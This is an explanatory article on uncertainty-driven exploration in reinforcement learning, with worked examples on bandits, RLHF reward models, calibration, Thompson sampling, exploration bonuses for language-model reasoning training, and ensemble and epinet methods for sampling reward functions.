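# Uncertainty-driven exploration in reinforcement learning, and the risks of acting on wrong uncertainty

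## Reward models, uncertainty and calibration

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns what to do by trying actions and observing how much reward follows. The agent has no labelled examples of the right answer, so it has to discover which actions are good. Each time it tries a poor action, it gives up the chance to take a good one.

Uncertainty-driven exploration is a group of methods for deciding which actions are worth trying. The agent predicts the reward of each action, estimates how far off each prediction may be, and favors actions whose reward it cannot yet predict well. Many of these methods add random variation to the predictions, with the most variation where the agent has the least data. For small problems, the right amount of variation can be calculated with elementary probability. For large neural networks it has to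 be approximated, and much of what can go wrong comes from errors in that approximation.

### The bandit problem

The multi-armed bandit, a small problem named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", illustrates the basic terms. A gambler faces a row of slot machines, each with its own unknown payout rate, and can pull one machine per round. The gambler is the agent, pulling a particular machine is an action, and the coins paid out are the reward. The policy is the gambler's rule for choosing a machine. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of their textbook, Sutton and Barto define a policy as a mapping from perceived situations to actions and allow it to include chance.

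Suppose machine A pays one coin on 50% of pulls and machine B pays one coin on 70%. An agent tries each machine once, then always pulls the one with the higher average payout. With probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, A pays on its first pull and B does not. B's average is then zero and A's can never fall to zero, so the agent keeps pulling A, the worse machine, forever.

This agent fails because it only exploits, meaning it always takes the action that looks best on present evidence. Exploration means choosing an action for the information it will provide as well as for its expected reward. An agent that only explored, alternating between A and B forever, would learn both rates very precisely but never use them to choose the better action.

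Regret measures such failures as the total reward lost by not always taking the best action. Each pull on A loses 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 coins in expectation. Over 1,000 pulls, the agent stuck on A loses about 200 coins and the agent that alternates loses 100. An agent that alternated for 100 pulls and then settled on B would lose 10. As Osband and colleagues (2017) point out in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, minimising regret amounts to maximising expected total reward. Regret is a better measure, though, because a reasonable method should drive its average towards zero. The stuck agent's average stays at 0.2 coins per pull however long it plays.

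In most problems, unlike slot machines, an action affects the choices that come next. A chess player may give up a piece now to win twenty moves later, and an agent that considered only the next reward would never make that sacrifice. An agent facing such problems needs an estimate of value, the expected total future reward from a given situation under a given policy. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the usual formula, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, in which a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17.

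### Reward models in two settings

A reward model is a learned function that predicts how much reward an action or answer will earn. Sutton and Barto treat rewards as easy to determine and values as hard, because the environment supplies rewards directly while the agent has to keep re-estimating values from experience. But the environment supplies a reward only after the agent acts, and only for the action it took, so the agent needs a prediction to choose well.

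For two slot machines, a reward model can be a table of each machine's average payout so far. A table is not enough for a system that places advertisements on web pages, because the system has to predict the chance of a click from descriptions of the page and the advertisement, including for combinations it has never shown. Murphy uses this as an example of a contextual bandit, in which the agent observes something about the situation before each choice, but its choice does not affect the next situation. Neural networks are common reward models for such problems, and they give a prediction for every input, even one unlike anything in the training data.

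In the first of two settings, the agent acts and receives a reward, which the reward model learns to predict. In the second, the environment provides no reward. For example, a developer may want a language model to give helpful answers, but helpfulness can't be measured directly. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgements instead. Raters read a prompt with two answers and pick the better one. The developer fits a reward model to many such choices, which learns to score answers, and then trains the language model to write answers that score highly.

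Raters give choices and not scores, so the fitting needs a formula that connects the two. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models by researchers at ETH Zurich, uses the standard one, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two answers and p is the probability that a rater prefers the first. If r₁ = 2 and r₂ = 1, the difference is 1 and p = 1 / (1 + 0.368) = 0.73. Equal rewards give p = 0.5. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the negative log of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. In the example, this penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked the first answer and 1.31 if they picked the second.

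Each comparison gives only one yes-or-no answer about the difference between two hidden scores, so it takes many comparisons to estimate a reward precisely. The formula also depends only on the difference between scores. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same probability, 0.73, as scores of 2 and 1, so two reward models can agree on every choice while their raw scores lie 100 points apart. Anyone who uses the gap between models to measure uncertainty must first remove that offset, a step that *RewardUQ* describes as crucial and often overlooked.

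### Two coins with the same forecast

Suppose one coin has landed heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses, and another has never been tossed and could have any bias. A sensible forecast for the probability of heads on the next toss is 0.5 for both coins, but for different reasons. The uncertainty about the first coin is almost all aleatoric, which means it comes from randomness in the outcome and more data would not remove it. The second coin also has epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, so more data would remove it.

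To make the contrast exact, we treat every bias p between 0 and 1 as equally likely before any toss. This distribution is the prior, and the distribution that remains after taking the data into account is the posterior. The posterior for the first coin is a narrow peak around 0.5, while for the second it is still the flat prior. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the variance of the next toss is the variance of p, which is the epistemic part, plus the average of p(1 − p), which is the aleatoric part.

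| | 500 heads in 1,000 tosses | Never tossed |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for the next toss | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Standard deviation of the bias | 0.016 | 0.289 |
| Epistemic part of the variance | 0.0002 | 0.083 |
| Aleatoric part of the variance | 0.2498 | 0.167 |
| Forecast after one further head | 0.5005 | 0.667 |

The total variance is 0.25 for both coins, so a measure of total uncertainty cannot distinguish them. The coins differ in the last row, where one more head barely changes the forecast for the first coin but raises the forecast for the second to two thirds.

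Now suppose each coin is a slot machine that pays one coin on heads. The two machines are equally good for a single pull, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept that the source of uncertainty may not matter to an agent that simply has to decide. It matters once the agent can postpone the decision or act to learn more. Over many pulls, an agent that knew the second machine's true rate could play the better machine and would average 0.625 coins per pull, against 0.5 without that knowledge. Only the second machine is worth investigating, because studying the first further could gain the agent almost nothing.

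This difference shows only in forecasts for several tosses together. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen et al., 2021) compares two agents that both give heads a probability of 2/3 on one toss. One is sure that the coin has that bias. The other thinks the coin either always lands heads, with probability 2/3, or always lands tails, with probability 1/3. The first agent gives three tails in a row a probability of 1/27, and the second gives it 1/3.

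In RLHF, every predicted choice has the same ambiguity. A predicted probability of 0.5 may mean that two answers are equally good, so raters will keep splitting evenly, or that the answers are unlike anything in the training data. *RewardUQ* follows the more common assumption that each answer has one fixed true reward and that all the randomness is in the rater's choice. Under that assumption, any uncertainty about the reward is epistemic. Some other work assumes that the reward varies too, in which case part of that uncertainty would remain even with unlimited data.

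Researchers disagree about how cleanly the two kinds of uncertainty can be separated. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, show that published definitions contradict each other even on a toy case. Suppose a learner has ruled out every bias except 0 and 1. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if defined as disagreement between the remaining candidates, but close to its minimum if defined by how many candidates remain. They also cite experiments in which, across many methods, estimates of the two kinds had rank correlations with each other between 0.8 and 0.999, so in practice the two estimates carried nearly the same information.

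A further objection is that "more data" doesn't specify which data. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a problem in which unlimited data from one region leave the uncertainty about another region unchanged, while a single observation from that other region removes all of it. Similarly, in a bandit problem, pulling machine A ten thousand times provides no information about machine B. For exploration, this is more a useful correction than an objection. The agent chooses where its data come from, so it needs to estimate whether trying a particular action would change its predictions.

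### Calibration

The posterior for a reward model is a distribution over reward functions, each weighted by how well it fits the data and the prior. These functions agree where data are plentiful and differ where data are scarce. An agent can use this disagreement directly, for instance by Thompson sampling, in which it draws one function at random from the posterior and acts as if that function were true.

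The spread describes the agent's beliefs, which can be wrong. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) stress in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that an action can be optimal under the agent's beliefs and still turn out badly, because those beliefs may not match reality. A prior that excludes the truth, or a network too rigid to represent it, can produce a narrow posterior centred on the wrong values.

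Calibration means that stated uncertainty matches the actual frequency or size of errors. If a reward model gives the first answer a 0.73 probability of being preferred in many pairs, raters should prefer it in about 73% of them. Ranges can be calibrated too. Suppose the model puts one answer's reward at 2 ± 0.5 and the other's at 1 ± 0.5. The difference then lies between 0 and 2, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a preference probability between 0.5 and 0.88. If such ranges are meant to hold nine times in ten, they should contain the true probability about that often. This is hard to check in RLHF because researchers observe only individual choices, not the true reward or probability.

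A model's forecasts can be well calibrated even when its estimate of epistemic uncertainty is wrong. Suppose half the coins in a bag always land heads and half always land tails. A forecaster who knows this and gives each coin a 0.5 chance of heads on its first toss is perfectly calibrated. A forecaster who believes every coin is fair makes the same forecasts and is just as well calibrated, but would see no reason to toss a coin to learn about it.

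An agent that explores by adding noise to its predictions faces this problem too. The noise misdirects exploration unless it is wider for options the agent has less data on. If the noise is wide for an untried machine and narrow for a familiar one, the agent tests the untried machine, then explores it less as results come in. If the noise is equal for both, the agent keeps sampling a machine it already has enough data on. If the noise is too narrow for a machine that happened to fail on its first pull, the agent can get stuck, like the one that never returned to machine B.

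In large networks, the size of the noise often comes from the disagreement among an ensemble of models trained on the same task, which is used as a measure of uncertainty. Young proved that this disagreement can shrink to zero while the true uncertainty remains, and that under other training conditions it reflects only the networks' random starting weights, at a scale determined by a training setting. In one of Young's experiments, the disagreement fell about a thousandfold while the true uncertainty did not change.

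## When exploring by uncertainty is worth the trouble

Estimating uncertainty takes extra computation, and the estimate can be wrong. Plain random exploration doesn't need one, so estimating uncertainty is worthwhile only when random exploration would take too long. That depends mainly on how many correct choices the agent must make before it sees an informative reward.

### Undirected randomness

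In ε-greedy exploration, the simplest common method, the agent usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward, but with a small probability ε it picks one uniformly at random. Another method, the entropy bonus, adds β × H to the training objective, where H = −Σ π(a) log π(a) is the entropy of the policy and π(a) is its probability of taking action a. Entropy is highest when all actions are equally likely, so a larger β pushes the policy closer to choosing evenly.

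Both methods are undirected, meaning that their randomness does not depend on what the agent has yet to learn. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* points out that such an agent keeps trying actions that its data have already shown to be poor. With the two slot machines that pay on 50% and 70% of pulls, an agent with ε = 0.1 never stops using 5% of its pulls on the worse machine. It loses only 0.01 coins per pull on average, which many developers would accept.

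When reward depends on a sequence of choices, the waste can grow exponentially. In the "deep-sea" problem from the same work, an agent starts in the top left corner of a grid, here 20 by 20, and moves down one row per step, going left or right. A chest in the bottom right corner holds either a treasure worth 1 or a bomb worth −1, with equal probability. The agent opens it only by going right 20 times in a row. Random choices succeed with probability (1/2)²⁰, or once in 1,048,576 episodes on average. An ε-greedy agent can do even worse, because each step right along this path carries a small penalty. Once the agent has learned about the penalty at a given step, it goes right there only 5% of the time if ε is 0.1.

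A directed agent can solve the same problem quickly. Suppose it assumes that the chest holds treasure until it learns otherwise, but doesn't know which of two buttons moves it right in each cell. In every episode it learns which button is correct for at least one more cell on the path, so it opens the chest within 20 episodes.

### Deep exploration

Deep exploration means planning several steps towards a place where the agent can learn something, even if the steps on the way bring neither reward nor information. An agent that values only the next reward and the next observation can't do this. In the deep-sea problem, it stops going right as soon as it knows what the buttons in the first cell do, because another step right from there would reduce its reward and reveal nothing new.

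Osband and colleagues illustrate this with four states, numbered 1 to 4, and two actions, "up" and "down". The agent has almost unlimited data on every action in every state, except that it has tried "down" in state 4 only once. Looking one step ahead, it is uncertain only about the value of that action. Looking two steps ahead, it is also somewhat uncertain about "up" in state 4 and "down" in state 3, because both can leave it in state 4, where it could then try "down". Each further step of planning carries the uncertainty further back, until it reaches state 1. The agent has nothing left to learn about state 1, but it is still uncertain about the value of heading from there towards state 4.

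Thompson sampling can use this if the agent draws a whole value function. In some draws "down" in state 4 looks very good, and so does the path to it, because the values along the path come from the same draw. The agent has to keep that draw for the whole episode. In the deep-sea problem, an agent that draws "treasure" or "bomb" once per episode heads for the chest in half of its episodes and can expect to solve the problem within 40 episodes. If it drew again at every step, it would turn back with probability one half at each one, and its chance of reaching the chest would again be 1 in 1,048,576.

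### Three rules for choosing an action

Three well-known rules use an uncertainty estimate to choose an action. They are easiest to compare in a bandit problem where machine A has paid out on 60 of 100 pulls and machine B on 1 of 2, with a flat prior over each payout rate.

The first rule uses upper confidence bounds. The agent takes the mean μ(a) and standard deviation σ(a) of its posterior for each action, calculates

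score(a) = μ(a) + β × σ(a)

and picks the highest score. The added term is an exploration bonus, which shrinks roughly as 1/√n after n pulls. The constant β sets how optimistic the agent is. With β = 1 it pulls B in this example, and with any β below about 0.56 it pulls A.

Thompson sampling has no such constant. The agent randomly draws a payout rate for each machine from its beliefs and pulls the machine with the higher draw, so it picks each machine with the probability it assigns to that machine being the better one.

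Information-directed sampling, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2014, weighs the cost of an action against what it teaches. For each action the agent calculates two quantities: the expected regret Δ(a), and the information gain g(a), which is the expected reduction in its uncertainty about which action is best. It then chooses the probabilities π of taking each action so as to minimise

Δ(π)² / g(π)

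where Δ(π) and g(π) are averages over those probabilities.

| | Machine A (60 of 100) | Machine B (1 of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 0.598 | 0.500 |
| Posterior standard deviation | 0.048 | 0.224 |
| Upper confidence score, β = 1 | 0.646 | 0.724 |
| Chance of a pull under Thompson sampling | 64% | 36% |
| Expected regret of one pull | 0.054 | 0.152 |
| Information about which is better (bits) | 0.00015 | 0.094 |
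| Chance of a pull under information-directed sampling | 46% | 54% |

The agent would learn almost nothing from another pull of A, so information-directed sampling tries B more often than Thompson sampling does. The difference is larger when an action is informative but can never be the best one. Suppose exactly one of 64 machines pays out, and a separate button pays nothing but lights up the right machine. Optimistic and Thompson-sampling agents never press the button, because no plausible reward function makes it the best action. They test the machines one by one and need 32.5 pulls on average to find the right one. Information-directed sampling presses the button on the first round.

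The rules also differ in what they require from the uncertainty estimate. Upper confidence bounds need one width per action. If all the widths are too small by the same factor, a larger β corrects them, but it can't correct a width that is too small for only one action. In problems with many steps, the way the widths combine also matters. If 20 steps have independent uncertainties, each with a standard deviation of 1, their total has a standard deviation of about 4.5, while 20 separate bonuses of 1 add up to 20. Osband and colleagues warn that setting bonuses separately in this way can make learning much less efficient.

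Thompson sampling needs whole reward functions drawn from the posterior, consistent across actions and steps, so a confidence width for each action is not enough. Information-directed sampling needs the most detailed uncertainty estimate, because the agent must predict how each possible outcome would change its beliefs. If that estimate mixed epistemic with aleatoric uncertainty, the agent would expect to learn from outcomes that are pure chance.

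Maximising an exploration signal can also lead to poor exploration even when the agent calculates the signal exactly. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) built a small environment in which maximising certain rewards for rarity, surprise or information gain leads to policies that learn strictly less than another available policy. They also proved that maximising the undiscounted sum of information gained avoids this problem if the agent considers a finite number of possible worlds and gives each a positive prior probability.

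### EUBRL and its guarantee

Some of the clearest recent evidence for directed exploration comes from problems small enough for exact calculation. Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, start from an objection to ordinary bonuses. If an agent is very uncertain about an action, its reward estimate for that action is unreliable, so adding a bonus to the estimate builds on a poor foundation. Their algorithm blends the two instead:

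r′ = (1 − P) × r + P × E

Here r is the predicted reward, E is the epistemic uncertainty multiplied by a scaling factor η, and P is E divided by its largest possible value. At maximum uncertainty, the agent ignores the predicted reward. The agent plans over future steps using r′, so it can seek out uncertainty several steps away.

The scaling factor η can change which action the agent prefers. In a simple version where E = η/√n after n visits, the formula becomes (1 − 1/√n) × r + η/n. With r = 0.8 and η = 5, an action visited 4 times scores 1.65 and one visited 100 times scores 0.77, so the agent prefers the less familiar action. With η = 1, the scores are 0.65 and 0.73, so the agent prefers the more familiar one.

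Ma and Lee prove that, with high probability, regret over T steps grows no faster than

√(SAT) / (1 − γ)^1.5 + S²A / (1 − γ)²

up to logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and γ the discount factor. The average regret per step therefore tends to zero. Once T reaches S³A/(1 − γ), the bound matches the best that any algorithm can guarantee, again up to logarithmic factors. For a 20 by 20 grid with two actions and γ = 0.99, that takes about 13 billion steps, so the theorem says little about performance early in training.

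The experiments cover the early stage. On Chain, a noisy five-state problem, EUBRL earned 3,473 over 1,000 steps, averaged across 500 random seeds. Thompson sampling earned 3,158, and a similar agent without a bonus 3,078. An older method with a variance-based bonus reached 3,465, so EUBRL's new formula added almost nothing there. On Loop, a deterministic problem, EUBRL earned 395, Thompson sampling 377, and the agent without a bonus 233.

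In the deep-sea problem, Thompson sampling scaled poorly as the grid grew, although Osband and colleagues' analysis favours it. Ma and Lee suspect that their version sampled too often. On a harder variant with random rewards and transitions, EUBRL with a more exploratory prior solved the problem with all 20 seeds.

The guarantee depends on the prior. Ma and Lee construct a two-machine bandit in which a confidently wrong prior makes the agent keep choosing the worse machine, with no limit on the number of mistakes. In all of their test problems, the agent can list the states in a table. They leave open how to estimate the uncertainty and plan with it when a neural network has to replace the table.

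### Exploration bonuses in reasoning training

Developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to help train language models to reason. The model writes several solutions to a maths or programming problem, a program checks each one, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. A widely used algorithm, GRPO, compares each solution's reward with the average for its group. If every solution in the group fails, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from them.

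This looks like the deep-sea problem. Reward comes only at the end, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that an early mistake can invalidate everything after it. But a trained language model does not choose at random. If it gets each of 20 steps right 90% of the time, it solves the problem in 12% of attempts. Directed exploration is therefore most useful on problems that the model almost never solves.

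Undirected randomness has done poorly in reinforcement learning for language models. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) found that an entropy bonus gave minimal gain over plain GRPO, though it clearly helps in robotics and games. *Can LLMs Guide Their Own Exploration?* (2025) found small gains on some measures and larger ones on others, but entropy kept rising after accuracy stopped improving. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to length, because over thousands of tokens the result becomes very sensitive to the bonus's weight, β, and the bonus can push the model towards choosing every token with equal probability.

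Directed bonuses have had more success. *CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested two. One rewards a solution for being improbable under the current model, with a cap so that an improbable wrong answer cannot earn a positive reward. The other gives the model several value estimators, each trained on a different resample of the data, and rewards the model where they disagree. The method gained about 3 points over standard training on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The researchers had first tried counting how often similar solutions appeared, but their grouping method put most solutions into the same few groups.

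Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, took a measure of novelty from the model's internal activations. They averaged the activations over each solution to get a vector h, and added to the reward a multiple of

hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, with Σ = λI + Σⱼ hⱼhⱼᵀ

where the sum runs over all solutions in the group. Suppose seven of eight solutions have the same vector of length 1, the eighth points in an unrelated direction, and λ = 1. Each of the seven gets a bonus of 1/8 and the eighth gets 1/2.

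The benefit appeared mainly when the model had many attempts per problem. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. On the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the bonus did as well in 80 attempts as the GRPO version did in 256. With few attempts, it sometimes did slightly worse. In separate tests that used the measure behind the bonus to select varied solutions without further training, the weakest models gained nothing or got worse, perhaps because their activations represented the problems poorly.

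Not all of these bonuses estimate epistemic uncertainty. A solution may be improbable under the model because it is a bad one. The bonus from Tuyls and colleagues compares a solution only with others in the same batch, so it does not account for what the model has already learned. Disagreement between value estimators comes closest to the posterior spread that Thompson sampling uses. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) proposes a bonus meant to capture epistemic uncertainty, but it relies on an exact program checker and would need recalibration for a noisy or learned one.

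There is also substantial evidence against adding a bonus directly. In *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, Punjwani and Goldblum (2026) added a novelty bonus to DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and gave it only to correct solutions. On five maths benchmarks, a 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 45.1% with the bonus and 45.6% without. The bonus also lowered scores on tests of general knowledge and instruction following below those of the original model. These drops were modest, but training could not correct them because the maths reward didn't measure those skills.

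The same bonus helped when Punjwani and Goldblum gave it to a separate model, the explorer, which they trained for 200 steps. They kept the explorer's shortest acceptable correct solution to each problem, up to 500 solutions in total, and trained a second model to imitate them. They then trained the second model for 100 steps without a bonus. Accuracy rose to 48.9% in one round. Spreading the same number of training steps over several rounds and explorers raised it to 51.8%, while ordinary training for four times as long reached only 47.3%. Replacing the novelty measure with either of two others lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 points, so separating the two models seems to matter more than the choice of measure.

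A bonus can also be unnecessary. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), a model that searched documents for answers improved more with the task reward alone than with a bonus for retrieving unusual sets of passages. The comparison is weak because a hardware conflict stopped the bonus run after 700 of 1,000 steps. But the original model already produced 40 to 45 different search sequences per problem, which left little for the bonus to add.

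Another option is to change the objective. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori et al., 2026) trains models to maximise pass@k itself. This gives a solution credit for raising the best result in its group, so a correct solution earns more credit when the others fail. The method beat plain GRPO and an entropy-based method on maths problems, without estimating uncertainty or novelty.

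### Whether gains on hard games carry over

Researchers working on Atari games had a similar problem years earlier. They often judged exploration methods by Montezuma's Revenge, a game where the player must make a long series of correct moves to score at all. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2020) asked whether progress on that game meant progress in general. They tested several exploration bonuses on the same learning agent, Rainbow, and compared each with ε-greedy on 60 games, with the same training for all.

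The bonuses clearly helped on Montezuma's Revenge, where three of the four averaged close to 5,000 points after 200 million frames, far above ε-greedy. No bonus showed a visible advantage on the other six games that researchers had classed as hard to explore, and ε-greedy won by a significant margin on Gravitar. Across all 60 games, the bonuses raised some scores and lowered others by roughly equal amounts. The effects were uneven after 50 million frames.

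| Game | ε-greedy | Random-network bonus | Count-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 553 | 2,790 | 2,550 |
| Gravitar | 1,148 | 991 | 636 |
| Venture | 1,460 | 1,435 | 1,118 |
| Seaquest | 4,916 | 5,037 | 19,228 |
| Battle Zone | 30,960 | 31,271 | 16,167 |
| Robotank | 62.2 | 62.0 | 4.6 |

The random-network bonus is the error of a network trained to imitate a fixed, randomly generated one. The error is large for unfamiliar screens and shrinks as the network trains on them. The count-based bonus depends on an estimate of how often the agent has seen similar screens.

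Ali Taïga and colleagues reached the same conclusion about the bonuses when they chose the settings on a different group of games and when they trained for a billion frames. They suggest that Rainbow already replays rare but important experiences more often, which may make a bonus redundant. NoisyNet, which adds learned noise to the network's weights instead of adding a bonus to the reward, was the only alternative to improve on ε-greedy by a significant margin across the full set of games.

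These results are stronger evidence against rewarding novelty than against using a posterior, because a new screen can be irrelevant to the score and neither bonus in the table measures uncertainty about value. Still, a developer who tested a method only on the game that motivated it would have reached the wrong conclusion about most of the other games.

### When simple randomness is enough

Short horizons favour simple randomness because the number of episodes random search needs grows exponentially with the number of correct choices required. A reward that needs 5 correct two-way choices takes 32 episodes to find on average, and one that needs 10 takes 1,024. Dense reward also makes simple randomness more effective. If each correct choice in a 20-step task earned something, the agent could learn the choices separately instead of having to get all 20 right by chance.

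Fast simulation can make long searches practical. A simulator that runs 1,000 episodes per second finishes 1,048,576 in under 18 minutes, while a robot that takes a minute per episode would need about two years. Osband and colleagues note that well-known systems for Go and Atari succeeded with naive exploration because they could train on enormous amounts of simulated data, in one case hundreds of billions to trillions of games. But at 50 choices, the same 1,000-episode-per-second simulator would need more than 35,000 years.

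Directed exploration is easiest to justify when each test is expensive. In a small study of protein design, Tuyls and colleagues generated 2,048 candidate sequences at a time and counted how many they had to check before finding a plausible one. Random selection took 240 checks on average, while picking candidates unlike those already chosen took 6.7. They used computed structure scores instead of laboratory tests. They still had to generate every candidate first, so the method is worthwhile only if checking a candidate costs much more than generating one.

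## Building a reward model that can be sampled

Thompson sampling needs a random draw from the posterior. For a single slot machine, a computer can make this draw using a textbook formula, but no practical formula exists for the posterior of a large neural network. In both cases, one can instead add random noise to the data and then fit the model in the usual way. For simple models, the fitted model is an exact draw from the posterior.

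### An exact sample from noisy data

Suppose each reward from a machine is the machine's unknown average θ plus noise from N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The agent's prior for θ is also N(0, 1). The agent pulls the machine three times, and the rewards add up to 1.8.

Precision is 1 divided by the variance, and with normal distributions, precisions add. The prior and the three rewards each contribute 1, so the posterior has a precision of 4 and a variance of 0.25. Its mean weights the prior mean and each reward equally, giving (0 + 1.8)/4 = 0.45. The posterior is therefore N(0.45, 0.25).

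The same mean comes from an ordinary fitting problem. It is the value of θ that minimises

(y₁ − θ)² + (y₂ − θ)² + (y₃ − θ)² + (0 − θ)²

where y₁, y₂ and y₃ are the rewards and the last term pulls the estimate towards the prior mean. To get a random sample, the agent adds fresh N(0, 1) noise to each reward, replaces the 0 in the last term with a random draw θ₀ from the prior, and fits again. With noise terms e₁, e₂ and e₃, the solution is

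θ̃ = (1.8 + e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + θ₀) / 4

Each of the four random terms has mean zero, so the mean of θ̃ is 0.45. Their sum has variance 4, and dividing it by 4 divides the variance by 16, giving 0.25. A sum of independent normal variables is also normal, so θ̃ has exactly the posterior distribution. If the noise terms add up to 0.6 and the prior draw is −0.8, the sample is 1.6/4 = 0.4, and the agent acts as if the machine's average reward were 0.4.

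Both sources of randomness are necessary. An untried machine has no rewards to add noise to, so all of the variation must come from the prior draw. After three rewards, the noise on the data supplies three quarters of the variance. After 99 rewards, the noise supplies 99% of the variance, and the total variance has fallen to 0.01.

*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* gives the same derivation for linear regression, in which the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The result is exact only if the assumptions hold. If the real noise had a variance of 4 and the agent assumed 1, its samples would have a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of the correct 0.76. With a neural network, the samples are approximate even if the assumptions hold, but the procedure of perturbing the data, drawing from the prior, and training still works.

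### Ensembles

Developers train several networks in parallel, each on its own perturbed copy of the data, and the agent picks one at random when it needs a sample. This avoids retraining a network before every decision, which would take too long. The perturbation can be fixed noise added to each reward or a random resample of the records, known as the bootstrap. A simple bootstrap includes each record in each network's data with probability one half. Resampling does not require the developer to specify the noise variance, and it adapts when some situations are noisier than others.

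An ensemble of K networks takes about K times as much compute to train and run as one network, and it can represent only K reward functions. If an action is best under one plausible function in 50, an ensemble of ten independent draws has an 82% chance of containing no function that ranks it first.

Reward models for language models can share most of this computation. Many designs keep one pretrained language model frozen, use it to turn each answer into a list of numbers called an embedding, and train several small networks, or heads, on top. *RewardUQ* keeps the heads different by starting each from different random weights and penalising the squared distance between its current and starting weights. A second penalty, on the square of the two answers' summed rewards, keeps each head's scores centred near zero, which limits the arbitrary offset between heads. Another design uses more compute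 to train separate low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights that modify the language model itself.

Heads on a frozen model can only use the information in its embedding. In the *RewardUQ* experiments, these heads did much better on a language model already tuned as a reward model than on a general one. The adapters depended less on the starting model.

A more basic problem is that resampling produces no variation where there are no data. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) describes an environment in which every reward so far has been zero. Any resample of those rewards is also all zeros, so every network may learn to predict zero everywhere, even in places the agent has never visited. If they do, their predictions don't differ, and the ensemble gives the agent no reason to explore.

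Dropout produces many predictions from a single network by randomly switching off parts of it, which takes less computation than training several networks. But Osband and colleagues proved that, at a fixed dropout rate, duplicating the whole dataset leaves the spread of these predictions unchanged. The spread would be the same after one observation of a reward of 0.5 as after a thousand, so an agent can't use it to decide when to stop exploring.

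### Random prior networks

The remedy in the same work is to give each ensemble member a second network with random weights that training never changes. Member k predicts

fₖ(x) + pₖ(x)

where fₖ is the trained network and pₖ is the fixed one, which plays the role of the prior draw. The slot machine shows why this is reasonable. With a prior draw of −0.8 and noisy rewards that add up to 2.4, the agent can hold −0.8 fixed and fit a correction to the remainder, with a penalty on the correction's size. The best correction is 1.2, and −0.8 + 1.2 = 0.4, the same sample as before.

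Training makes the sum fₖ + pₖ match the data where there are any, so the members agree there. Elsewhere, training does little to make fₖ cancel pₖ, so the members tend to disagree. In the environment that has given no reward, some members now predict a positive reward in unvisited places, and an agent that follows one of these members will go there.

*RewardUQ* includes a prior draw in another way, by pulling each network's weights towards a random starting point. In a linear model this is equivalent to adding a fixed function, but Osband and colleagues found that adding the function worked significantly better in deep reinforcement learning. They suggest two reasons. First, a network has far more weights than outputs, so it is easier to express a prior belief about the outputs. Second, the starting weights affect how well training goes, and a separate prior network lets the developer choose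 them with only training in mind.

Each member requires running one extra network, which does not need training. The developer must choose the prior's scale and shape, whereas NoisyNet learns the size of its noise during training. Later experiments showed that a poor choice of shape can remove the disagreement between members even far from the data.

### Epistemic neural networks

An epistemic neural network takes a random input z, called the epistemic index, alongside the usual input x. Each value of z gives a complete reward function, so drawing a new z gives a new reward function. An ensemble of ten models is a special case in which z is a random whole number from 1 to 10.

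The index also produces joint forecasts. Suppose two values of z are equally likely, and one gives a 0.9 probability that a rater prefers the first answer while the other gives 0.1. The forecast for one rater is 0.5. The forecast that two raters both prefer the first answer is (0.9² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.41. An ordinary network that predicted 0.5 for each rater would give 0.5² = 0.25.

Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, designed a small add-on called an epinet, which gives an existing network an epistemic index:

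f(x, z) = μ(x) + σᴸ(φ(x), z) + σᴾ(φ(x), z)

Here μ is the original network, φ(x) is a set of features from inside it, σᴸ is a small trainable network and σᴾ is a fixed random one. The index z is a list of numbers drawn at random from a normal distribution. In a typical design, σᴾ contains one small fixed network for each number in z and adds up their outputs, weighted by those numbers. Since z varies continuously, the epinet can produce an unlimited number of functions. The developers also prevent the epinet's training from changing φ, which they found made it more reliable on new data.

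The large network has to run only once per input, however many values of z the agent tries. On ImageNet, a standard image-classification dataset, a network with an epinet had fewer parameters than two ensemble members but made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100. Adding the epinet barely changed accuracy on single images. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) found that the advantage in joint predictions remained when the test data differed from the training data.

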